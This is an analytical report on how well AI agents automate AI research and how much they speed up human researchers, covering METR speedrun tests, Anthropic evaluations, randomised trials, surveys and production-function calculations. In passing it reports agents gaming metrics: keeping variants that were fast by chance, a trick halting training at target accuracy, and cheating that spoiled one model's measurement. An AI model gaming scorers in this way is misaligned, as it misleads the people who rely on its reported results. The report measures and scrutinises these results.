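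The human baseline comes mainly from two prolific contributors. They estimated that six of their records took 142 hours and improved the time by 9.8 percent in total, or about 14 hours per percentage point. METR also had a Claude model estimate the effort behind every record, raised those estimates because they were too low, and settled on 16 hours per percentage point. At $150 an hour, a 1 percent improvement costs about $2,500.

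Six models then worked alone for up to five days and $10,000 each, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. All of them seemed to make progress at first. Training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest will tend to keep some that were fast by chance. When METR reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times, the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300.

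Opus 4.8 did best, with a final improvement of about 1.5 percent. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have bought a 4 percent improvement. METR's explanation is that agents quickly find the easy improvements but can't find the harder ones. A lab therefore can't double the gain by running the agent twice, and an agent will look worse on a problem that other agents have already worked on.

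The agents' gains were also less useful than their size suggests. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's, and called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". One rejected trick stopped training as soon as the model reached the target accuracy. The maintainer admired GPT-5.5's overhaul of how the program loads its data, which is the kind of change that human contributors often make.

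These results depend heavily on the assumed price of human work. If human work costs $1,000 per 1 percent improvement, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR expects the comparison between models to be more reliable than the dollar values, although GPT-5.5 moves slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 in the $1,000 case. The agents had constant access to 32 chips and spent 70 to 90 percent of their money on experiments, probably wastefully. METR doubts that a more economical set-up would have found much larger speed-ups.

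A post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a much more favourable estimate of cost, with frontier models completing tasks at their 50 percent time horizon for roughly 3 percent of what a person would cost. Both findings can be true, because a task in METR's suite ends once the agent passes, while the speedrun always leaves further improvements to find, and dozens of people have already tried and failed to find them.

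METR also had to prevent the model from relying on improvements it remembered. In earlier runs that started from a 2024 record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements", which people had found after that record. A lab at the frontier has no later records for its model to remember, so METR did not count those runs as evidence and moved the starting point to March 2026.

### Anthropic's two tests

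Anthropic has run a similar optimisation task on every model it releases, with much larger gains. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a 4x speed-up. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026.

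Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun took two years to achieve a 33-fold speed-up, and Opus 4.8 could then add only 1.5 percent. The models and tasks differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably the starting code. Anthropic says the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement that code leaves, and warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. Specialists have already spent years tuning a lab's main training code, so AlphaEvolve's 1 percent cut in Gemini's training time is a more realistic guide to how much that code can still be improved.

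Anthropic considers the comparison between models more informative. In eleven months, Claude's result rose from roughly what a person achieves in a morning to thirteen times that. But the human figure covers only the first day, and Anthropic doesn't say how far a person would get in a month. The results of RE-Bench and PaperBench suggest that people gain more from extra time than models do. The test will also become less informative as Claude approaches the fastest speed the hardware allows, because a much better model could then score only slightly higher.

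Tests of optimising code towards a fixed goal don't measure how well a model decides what to try next in an investigation. To test this, Anthropic took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic gave several Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which had access to how the session turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the human's choice was better. It favoured the model's proposal 51 percent of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

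With 129 cases, chance alone could shift each of these figures by about eight points either way, so the rise is probably real but its size is uncertain. The more serious issue is that Anthropic chose these moments because the human had gone wrong, so, as it acknowledges, this isn't a like-for-like comparison with human judgement. Where the researcher's choice was strong, models won only about 20 percent of the time.

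The two results allow a rough estimate of who would choose better overall. Suppose every decision in a session belongs to one of these two groups, and let q be the share of detours. The model's overall win rate is then 0.64q + 0.20(1 − q), which reaches one half when q is about 0.68. On this estimate, Anthropic's researchers still choose better than the model on average unless more than about two thirds of their decisions are detours. The model could still be useful as a second opinion if someone can tell when to follow its advice. Nobody had carried out the model's proposals, so the judge could not assess their results.

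### Open-ended research questions

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know what happens when nobody supplies a metric. Earlier projects had submitted AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, but reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would reject about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones.

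Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central question of a good paper that wasn't public yet, then had the paper's authors grade the result. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't have memorised the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question. The team did this for two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agent, Opus 4.8, got six days, $3,000 for its own use and additional money for chips.

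The agents did all the engineering without help. They fixed crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers, although 9 of the project's 11 collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck in a loop of errors. But the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents' first ideas were sensible and resembled the authors' own, but problems began when the agents tested them. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. In the other project, the agent tried six approaches on small or artificial data and dismissed them all within fourteen hours. With more than 100 hours left before the original deadline, it decided to argue that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

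AI reviewers told the agents about many of the flaws that human graders later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They showed little sign of the cheating that spoiled the GPT-5.6 Sol measurement, and they gave up their more marketable claims when the data didn't support them. Perhaps they had less to exploit, since no automatic scorer decided the outcome.

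A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold failed in much the same way, though it used up its budget in just over two days and did find realistic data. The similar failure makes it less likely that a poor scaffold explains the results.

The evidence is still limited. There were only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest models, because the company had deliberately limited what Claude Fable 5 can do in frontier AI research. But METR's November tests on newer models support the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations,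 and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

How much this matters depends on what drives AI progress. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the kind of work Claude is good at. On this view, a lab could speed up a lot with agents that could never produce a paper NeurIPS would accept. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research.

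The speedrun is a good test of Anthropic's argument because it consists of incremental work with a perfect scorer. If execution is what counts, agents should do very well at it. Yet the two human contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". The agents had far more computing power but mostly adjusted settings. Newer models may do better, but even incremental research seems to require more judgement than Anthropic's argument implies.

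### What low and high scores can establish

A low score is most informative when the testers did everything they could to help the model. A model that fails even with a good scaffold, plenty of money and a cleaner version of the task than researchers face almost certainly can't do the real work alone. The shadow evaluations and the speedrun are fairly good evidence that Opus 4.8 couldn't have replaced Anthropic's researchers.

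The way a test is run can easily make a model look weaker than it is. Kirgis and colleagues got noticeably worse papers when they ran Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning, and some agents declare a job finished long before the budget runs out unless told to continue. A low score also doesn't rule out a large contribution to the next model, because all these tests measure agents working alone. A researcher who supplies the judgement and leaves the engineering to an agent may achieve far more than either would alone.

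High scores are weaker evidence, mainly because of how testers choose tasks. Testers need problems that a program can score, and labs can most easily train models on these same problems because reinforcement learning works best where success is easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow from broad capabilities, since a model may get much better at optimising AI research benchmarks without improving as much elsewhere. METR has found that agents' performance drops substantially when it judges their work as a whole instead of with an automatic scorer. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, but warns that the underlying index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

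Even a high score on a real research problem may not carry over to the next model. In Anthropic's project on weak models supervising strong ones, two researchers working for a week closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Claude agents closed 97 percent, for about $18,000 in computing. But the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so it was much less valuable to Claude's successor than one would expect from the score.

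The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside the labs now contradict the time horizons estimated from benchmarks. OpenAI's agents, for example, complete only 35 percent of the research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). This figure and a benchmark horizon of a work week probably measure different things, though they would be hard to reconcile if they measured the same one. OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the agents and may give better models harder ones, while METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear end.

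## Measuring how much faster researchers work

A model that fails a research task on its own can still save a researcher hours on it. Evaluators can't measure this task speed-up by having the same person do the task twice, once with AI and once without, because having done it before would make the second attempt faster.

### How a randomised trial works

Evaluators get around this by using many tasks and leaving it to chance which ones get AI. METR (2026) describes how this works in its trials with software developers:

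1. A developer writes down each task they intend to do.
2. A random draw assigns the task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed".
3. The developer does the task under that rule and records the time.
4. METR compares the average times for the two groups of tasks.

Developers choose their tasks before the draw so that they can't pick tasks to suit the result. If they decided for themselves when to use AI, they would use it where it helps most, and the two groups of tasks would no longer be alike. With enough tasks, a random draw makes the groups about equally hard. Each developer also does some tasks with AI allowed and some without, so an unusually fast developer lowers the average time in both groups. Anthropic's comparison of engineers who did and didn't adopt coding agents lacks these safeguards.

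The task speed-up is T₀ / T₁, where T₀ is the average time without AI and T₁ is the average time with AI allowed. Developers may ignore AI on tasks that allow it, so the trial measures the effect of having AI available.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported METR's first trial of this kind in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen open-source developers did 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. On tasks that allowed AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, a speed-up factor of about 0.84. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

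The slowdown is no longer a useful estimate, since those models are long out of date and the developers knew their own code unusually well. The developers' mistake still matters because they had just done the work themselves and were wrong even about whether AI had helped.

### Developers who won't work without AI

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks between them.

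| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so the raw data can't rule out that AI made no difference. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because the trial is missing many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers than before refused to take part, because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers told METR that they held back some tasks for the same reason. One held back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after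 getting used to Uber.

Leaving out even a few tasks can greatly change the measured speed-up. Suppose a developer has 20 tasks. Fourteen take four hours each with or without AI, and the other six take 20 hours each without AI and two hours with it. All 20 take 176 hours without AI and 68 with it, a speed-up of 2.6 times. If the developer withholds those six tasks from the trial, it will show no speed-up.

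This example is extreme, and METR thinks that selection affects only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing developers are probably the keenest users of AI, so they may most resemble the staff of a frontier lab. Some may also have stayed away because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, though its interviews and surveys suggest that higher expectations of AI were the main reason.

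The trial had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the hardest tasks, the average time without AI is too short and AI looks less useful than it is. The finished work also sometimes differed in quality, for example in how many tests a developer wrote. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

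METR is considering several other designs. One is to give everyone the same task, as in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), a trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in which programmers had to build a simple web server as fast as possible. Participants in such a trial can't withhold tasks, but the result may not apply to other work, and hardly any AI research resembles that task.

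METR could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have less reason to hide particular tasks, but more reason to refuse to take part. The results would also be noisier, because some people work much faster than others and METR could no longer compare each person's work with AI to their own work without it. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. But as models improve, tasks take longer without AI relative to with it, which makes every such trial more expensive.

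### Asking people how much AI helps

A company can survey its staff without taking AI away from anyone. Chan and colleagues consider staff surveys among the easiest measures for a company to adopt, while trials take much more effort.

In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. The speed question asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was threefold. METR asked about value in three ways:

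- How many months would you have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team have to hire to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

The median gain in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. "Value" meant whatever the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

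METR gives an example of how AI can make someone much faster without making their work much more valuable. An academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to make a small website, which would have taken 30 times as long by hand. AI doesn't affect the other 36 hours. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the academic can claim to work 3.9 times as fast. But without AI they would never have spent three weeks on the website, and it may not have improved their research.

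Some confusion remained despite the careful wording. METR designed two of the questions to have matching answers, so someone who said they would have needed two months for the same work should also have said they would have produced half the value in one month. The answers still differed noticeably. Answers to the three value questions did correlate moderately, and METR removed only 10 respondents for poor data, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

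METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. For two of them, it could see public results of the work, and it was confident that both had overstated their gain. It doubted two others' claims about what agents had done, and it had too little information to judge another two. The seventh did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value.

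METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools. The median respondent would give up 29 percent of a month's salary for a month of access, which seems consistent with a large gain. METR considers this weak evidence because the answers varied enormously and some people would have paid more than their entire estimated salary. Employees might also offer far less than the tools are worth, because their employer receives most of the benefit of their extra work.

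The sample is another weakness. METR recruited people through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2 percent of those it emailed responded. People with strong views on AI may have been more willing to take a long survey.

### Anthropic's fourfold gain

Anthropic's March 2026 poll on Claude Mythos Preview covered people who do the work that matters most here. It had 130 respondents, far more than the 16 whose answers Anthropic had used in a decision on a capability threshold for an earlier model. According to Anthropic, the median answer was about four times as much output as without any AI. The Mythos Preview system card gives a geometric mean of about four and describes the spread of answers as wide. A few very large answers affect a geometric mean less than an ordinary average, because it is calculated by multiplying the answers and taking a root.

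It is much less clear what "output" meant. *Redwood Research's If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complained, when little more than the system card's brief description was public, that a fourfold gain could mean very different things:

- AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings.
- AI is as useful as having four times as many employees with similar skills.
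- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.
- AI does some large share of the work, which someone has converted into a multiple.

Redwood Research considers the first of these far more valuable than the second, because four people can't do a job four times as fast if its steps must be done in order. The third can be true even when the gain is modest. For example, a researcher might spend ten hours a week on meetings and reading, which AI doesn't speed up, and 30 hours on coding, which it makes five times as fast. Without AI, the same work would take 10 + 150 = 160 hours, four times as long. But without AI, the researcher would spend the 30 coding hours on only the most important fifth of the code. If that fifth accounts for half of the code's value, AI has doubled the value of the coding and left the value of the meetings and reading unchanged.

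According to Anthropic's June account, the question was about "the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". This should exclude new dashboards and tools that nobody would have built by hand, but it doesn't exclude low-value work within a project, such as a tenth variant of an experiment when three would have been enough. METR also suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they do now, many of which they chose because AI makes them easy.

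Redwood Research guesses, with low confidence, that AI was about as useful to Anthropic as making everyone work 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. This is not a measurement either, but it shows how much informed people can disagree. Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was "somewhat lower" than fourfold, though it finds large gains plausible.

Anthropic's figure of fourfold output is more comparable to METR's survey question about speed than to its questions about value. The median answer on speed was threefold, so the two results conflict less than they first seem to. Anthropic's researchers also had a model that most of METR's respondents couldn't use, so a somewhat larger speed-up would be unsurprising.

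### Memory, enthusiasm and low-value work

People are bad at judging how much time they save. Participants in METR's first trial believed they were 1.25 times as fast with AI when they were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers made an error of the same size, their estimated fourfold gain would actually be about 2.7-fold. But nobody has shown that the error stays the same for better models or larger gains. METR knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that has collected both survey answers and experimental results on the same measure from the same people.

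People who know about this mistake may answer differently. METR's own staff reported the lowest gains in value of any group in its survey. METR leans towards thinking this is because they knew about the earlier trial and corrected for the mistake. They may also have overcorrected, or had work that AI helps with less.

People also have to remember the baseline. *Anthropic's Claude at Work Survey* asked employees to choose which of five bands matched the percentage of their work that had involved AI 12 months earlier. Few people would have kept records of this. In METR's survey, the median respondent put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, close to the 1.25 times that developers in the first trial believed at the time. So people may remember fairly well what they believed in early 2025, but the trial found that this belief was wrong, at least for its developers.

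Excitement about a new model adds to the problem. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic heard several claims that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed, or different in kind, according to its system card. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic mainly checked positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

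All this matters beyond the surveys, because Cunningham and colleagues rely on engineers' reported gains in estimating whether AI progress has become self-sustaining.

### Records of real work

Records from ordinary work, such as transcripts of what people and their coding agents did, don't depend on memory. METR (2026) studied 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. It used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, then compared these estimates with the time people actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to about 13-fold.

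METR treats these numbers as a soft upper limit and believes the true gain in productivity was substantially lower. The transcripts cover only work for which people chose to use Claude Code, so they leave out whatever AI couldn't help with. They also include tasks that people would never have done by hand. The time the work would have taken without AI is also only a model's estimate, though the same model can make that estimate for everyone.

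Companies can also compare output before and after a change in how people use AI. This can cover far more people than a trial, and they carry on with their normal work. But suppose a company tells its developers to double their output with AI, and the number of merge requests (proposals to add a change to the shared code) then doubles. The developers might have worked longer hours or split large changes into smaller ones, so the increase would be better evidence that they can meet a target than of how much AI helped them.

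### A trial a lab could run now

A lab could avoid much of the trouble in METR's trials by comparing its newest model with the previous one instead of with no AI. Few researchers would refuse to go back to the previous model for a month. This comparison also comes closest to measuring how much a model contributes to its successor.

The best time to run a randomized experiment is just before a new model becomes available inside the company. Each team would list its planned work and estimate the value of each item. The lab would then give the new model to a randomly chosen half of the teams and have the others wait a month. Assigning whole teams is better than assigning individuals, because people on a team share code and could pass tasks to whoever has the new model. Both groups should have the same budget for chips. At the end of the month, managers from other teams would judge how much valuable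 work each team had finished, without knowing which model it had used.

If the new model lets people do 10 percent more work, a company that keeps it from half of its staff for a month of 20 working days loses only about as much work as the whole staff does in one day. Being first to release the next model may matter more to a lab than that lost work, but the delay is short.

The number of tasks is a bigger obstacle. In METR's second trial, the confidence interval for the new developers was 24 percentage points wide. METR would have needed about three times as many tasks as those developers completed to have a good chance of detecting a 10 percent difference. A trial with whole teams needs even more work to reach the same precision, so a lab with a few dozen research teams might have to combine results from several model releases or settle for detecting only large gains.

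The lab should also ask everyone in the trial to estimate how much faster the model made them before they see the results. It would then know how far its staff overestimate the help they get, and could correct for this in later surveys, which are much cheaper to run than trials.

For a lab that won't run a trial, METR recommends better surveys that ask about value instead of speed and go to enough people. METR would also ask managers or staff who study productivity, since they are closer to decisions about what AI is worth. It suggests offering employees money to give up AI for a month and actually taking it away from some who accept, so that employees have a reason to name a realistic price. Chan and colleagues recommend using surveys to find out whether AI helps safety research as much as capabilities research. Redwood Research would prefer an outside organisation to run the surveys.

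A trial of the new model against the old one would measure how much the new model increases the amount of valuable work people finish in the first month. It wouldn't measure how much AI has helped in total, because both groups have AI. It would also miss what people learn to do with the model after six months, and research by agents that don't belong to any team. Because both groups share the lab's chips, if teams with the new model submit more experiments, the other teams wait longer in the queue. The difference between the groups will then be larger than the gain the lab gets once everyone has the new model.

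## From faster researchers to faster progress

Even if a trial confirmed that AI makes a lab's staff four times as fast, as Anthropic's employees estimated, the lab's models wouldn't improve four times as fast. AI speeds up only part of a researcher's work, experiments need chips as well as people, and some progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't provide. A short calculation for each limit shows how much of the fourfold gain remains, using illustrative inputs rather than measurements of any particular lab.

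### When AI speeds up only part of the work

Computer engineers use a rule called Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up one part of it. If a share p of the work goes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Take a researcher who works 40 hours a week and spends 60 percent of them on coding and other tasks that AI makes four times as fast. Those 24 hours shrink to six. The other 16 hours, spent on meetings, reading results and deciding what to do next, stay as they are. The week's work now takes 22 hours, so the researcher is 1/(0.4 + 0.6/4) = 1.8 times as fast.

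Making AI even faster at the same tasks adds little. If it did them ten times as fast, the researcher would be 2.2 times as fast, and if it did them instantly, 2.5 times. An AI that was still only four times as fast but helped with 80 percent of the work would also make the researcher 2.5 times as fast. Once AI does most of the coding, further gains depend mainly on whether it can help with the rest of the work.

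It isn't clear whether this step applies to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. If they were counting all their work, including meetings, their answer already allows for the work that AI doesn't speed up. If they were thinking mainly of coding, 1.8 is a better estimate.

Amdahl's law is also optimistic because it assumes that people can spend the time they save on whatever is holding up the work. A programmer who finishes early can't always do the reviewing that a colleague is behind on. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) show how much a gain can shrink on the way to a finished product. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180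 percent more commits, but they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases, the packaged versions that users can install.

The gap between the gains in commits and releases is slightly smaller when both figures exclude agents that work alone. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for these agents, because they can't release software. Without them, commits rose by 140 percent. Most of that gain still disappeared before release, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to the need for people to review code and launch products. In the four app stores they studied, the number of new apps grew, but people didn't use new apps any more than before.

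These developers don't work at AI labs, and nobody assigned them their tools at random. Releases may also contain more or better work than they used to, which a count of releases would miss. But a lab has similar steps between a researcher's code and the next model. Somebody has to check the result of an experiment, repeat it at a larger scale and decide whether to include the change in the final run.

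### When researchers get faster but chips don't

Even a researcher who is four times as fast at everything has to wait for experiments to run. Economists describe such situations with a production function, a formula for how much output comes from given amounts of each input. Let L be research labour and K experiment compute, both set to 1 before AI arrives. A common choice for research output is

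R = (0.4 × L^ρ + 0.6 × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The numbers 0.4 and 0.6 are the weights on labour and compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a lab can use one in place of the other. When σ is low, extra researchers help little without extra chips, but when it is high, they can make up for a shortage of chips, for example by thinking longer before each experiment.

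If AI makes labour four times as productive and compute stays the same, then L = 4 and K = 1:

- When the two substitute poorly (σ = 0.5), R = 1/(0.4/4 + 0.6) = 1.43.
- When they substitute moderately well (σ = 1), the formula turns into L^0.4 × K^0.6, and R = 4^0.4 = 1.74.
- When they substitute well (σ = 2), R = (0.4 × 2 + 0.6)² = 1.96.

So fourfold labour doesn't even double research output. The three results are fairly close together, but they would be very different for a much larger gain in labour:

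| Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 1.1 | Labour × 4 | Labour × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 1.43 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.74 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.96 | 21 |

If a new model makes staff 10 percent more productive than the previous one did, research output rises by about 4 percent, whatever the elasticity σ is. The weight on labour therefore matters much more than the elasticity for a single model's contribution. The elasticity becomes decisive when AI provides the equivalent of a hundred times as many researchers, which is why it matters so much in arguments about self-sustaining acceleration.

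The weight of 0.4 is an informed guess. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab divides its budget sensibly, the weight on an input equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one third and σ = 1, quadrupling labour would multiply research output by 1.59.

The formula also leaves out the computing that AI labour uses, even though agents run on the same chips as experiments. If the agents behind the fourfold gain used a fifth of the lab's research computing, K would fall to 0.8, and the moderate case would drop from 1.74 to 1.52.

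### How much labs spend on experiments

Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. It starts from a total of about $5 billion, which comes from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. Part of the total also depends on Epoch's assumption that OpenAI spread its research computing costs over two years in its accounts. The cost of the final runs is even less certain. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5, the largest of them, used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips.

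Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, later disclosed their spending when they listed their shares. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared that spending with the estimated cost of the models each company had released. Final runs accounted for 22.6 percent of research and development compute at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The companies spent $141 million and $216 million respectively, a small fraction of OpenAI's budget, so the pattern isn't limited to the largest labs.

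The remainder includes experiments, generating synthetic data, and training models that the company never releases. These are shares of spending, and experiments probably make up a smaller share of the actual calculations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, because jobs fail and researchers stop to find out why.

We can't infer the elasticity from the share a lab spends on experiments. A lab might spend most of its compute on experiments because nothing can replace them, or because chips have become so cheap compared with people that it uses chips wherever it can.

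### One dataset, two opposite answers

How labs responded as chips became cheaper should help decide between these explanations. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. For each lab and year, they estimated staff numbers, pay, research compute and the price of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a lab increases its compute per employee when pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of compute.

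Their basic model gives σ = 2.58, so labour and compute are good substitutes. But labs now train far larger models, and an experiment that was informative for GPT-2 may be much too small for GPT-5. Their alternative model therefore replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. This gives σ = −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that people can't replace experiments at all.

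With a weight of 0.4 on labour, fourfold labour would double research output under the first estimate and add nothing under the second.

Neither number is very reliable, because there are only 27 observations and the staff figures include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute. The exact fraction doesn't affect the estimates, but a change in it over time would make them wrong. The problem is worst for the alternative model, because the assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year, and that number is the input whose effect they want to measure.

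The basic estimate of 2.58 also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. One of the paper's robustness checks calculates it differently and gets 0.89, which the paper calls qualitatively similar to its main result. But in the paper's own theory, inputs can replace each other when the value is above 1 and hold each other back when it is below 1, so the two estimates imply opposite conclusions.

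Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a mathematical model of self-improving AI, treats experiment compute as a possible bottleneck but leaves it out of the equations. For software development outside the labs, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of only 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. Their estimate concerns a bottleneck in human effort rather than compute, so it can't settle the question.

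Cunningham and colleagues would like labs to randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each team gets. Since this is expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers might not distinguish very well between values of σ. In the formula above, doubling labour multiplies output by 1.25 when σ is 0.5 and by 1.36 when it is 2, and few managers could tell these apart. Asking about ten times as many researchers would separate the two cases much better, because output would be multiplied by 1.6 when σ is 0.5 and by 3.5 when it is 2, but managers have no experience of such an increase.

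Compute isn't fixed either. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's research and development compute spending was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It also reports that OpenAI committed to spending around $50 billion on all compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A lab can also move chips from serving customers to research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and this trade-off came up in ten of the interviews.

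More chips relieve the bottleneck and make the AI labour more useful, but the extra progress is then partly due to the chips. If progress depends on near-frontier experiments, the number of chips has to grow as fast as the frontier models just to keep the number of experiments constant.

### Better algorithms are only part of progress

More research output leads to better algorithms, but effective compute depends on both algorithmic efficiency and training compute. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, the figure Cunningham and colleagues use, and training compute grows 4.5-fold, the middle of the range they give. Effective compute then grows 3 × 4.5 = 13.5-fold a year.

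Growth by the same factor every year counts as steady progress, because each multiplication adds about the same number of points on the Epoch index. Doubling the speed of progress therefore means multiplying by 13.5 twice a year, which is 182-fold annual growth. Likewise, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress means efficiency grows ninefold a year instead of threefold.

If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress and training compute keeps growing as before, effective compute grows 9 × 4.5 = 40.5-fold a year. Total progress is then faster by a factor of

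ln 40.5 / ln 13.5 = 1.4.

To double the pace of total progress through algorithms alone, the lab would need efficiency to grow 182/4.5 = 40.5-fold a year, about 3.4 times the original algorithmic pace (ln 40.5 / ln 3 = 3.4). METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. On these numbers, that would require either this algorithmic speedup or much faster growth in compute.

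This table applies the three calculations in sequence. For each elasticity, the first row shows the result if staff are four times as fast at all of their work, and the second shows the result if they are four times as fast at 60 percent of it.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up of staff | Research uplift | Acceleration of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.43 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.22 | 1.09 |
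| 1 | 4 | 1.74 | 1.31 |
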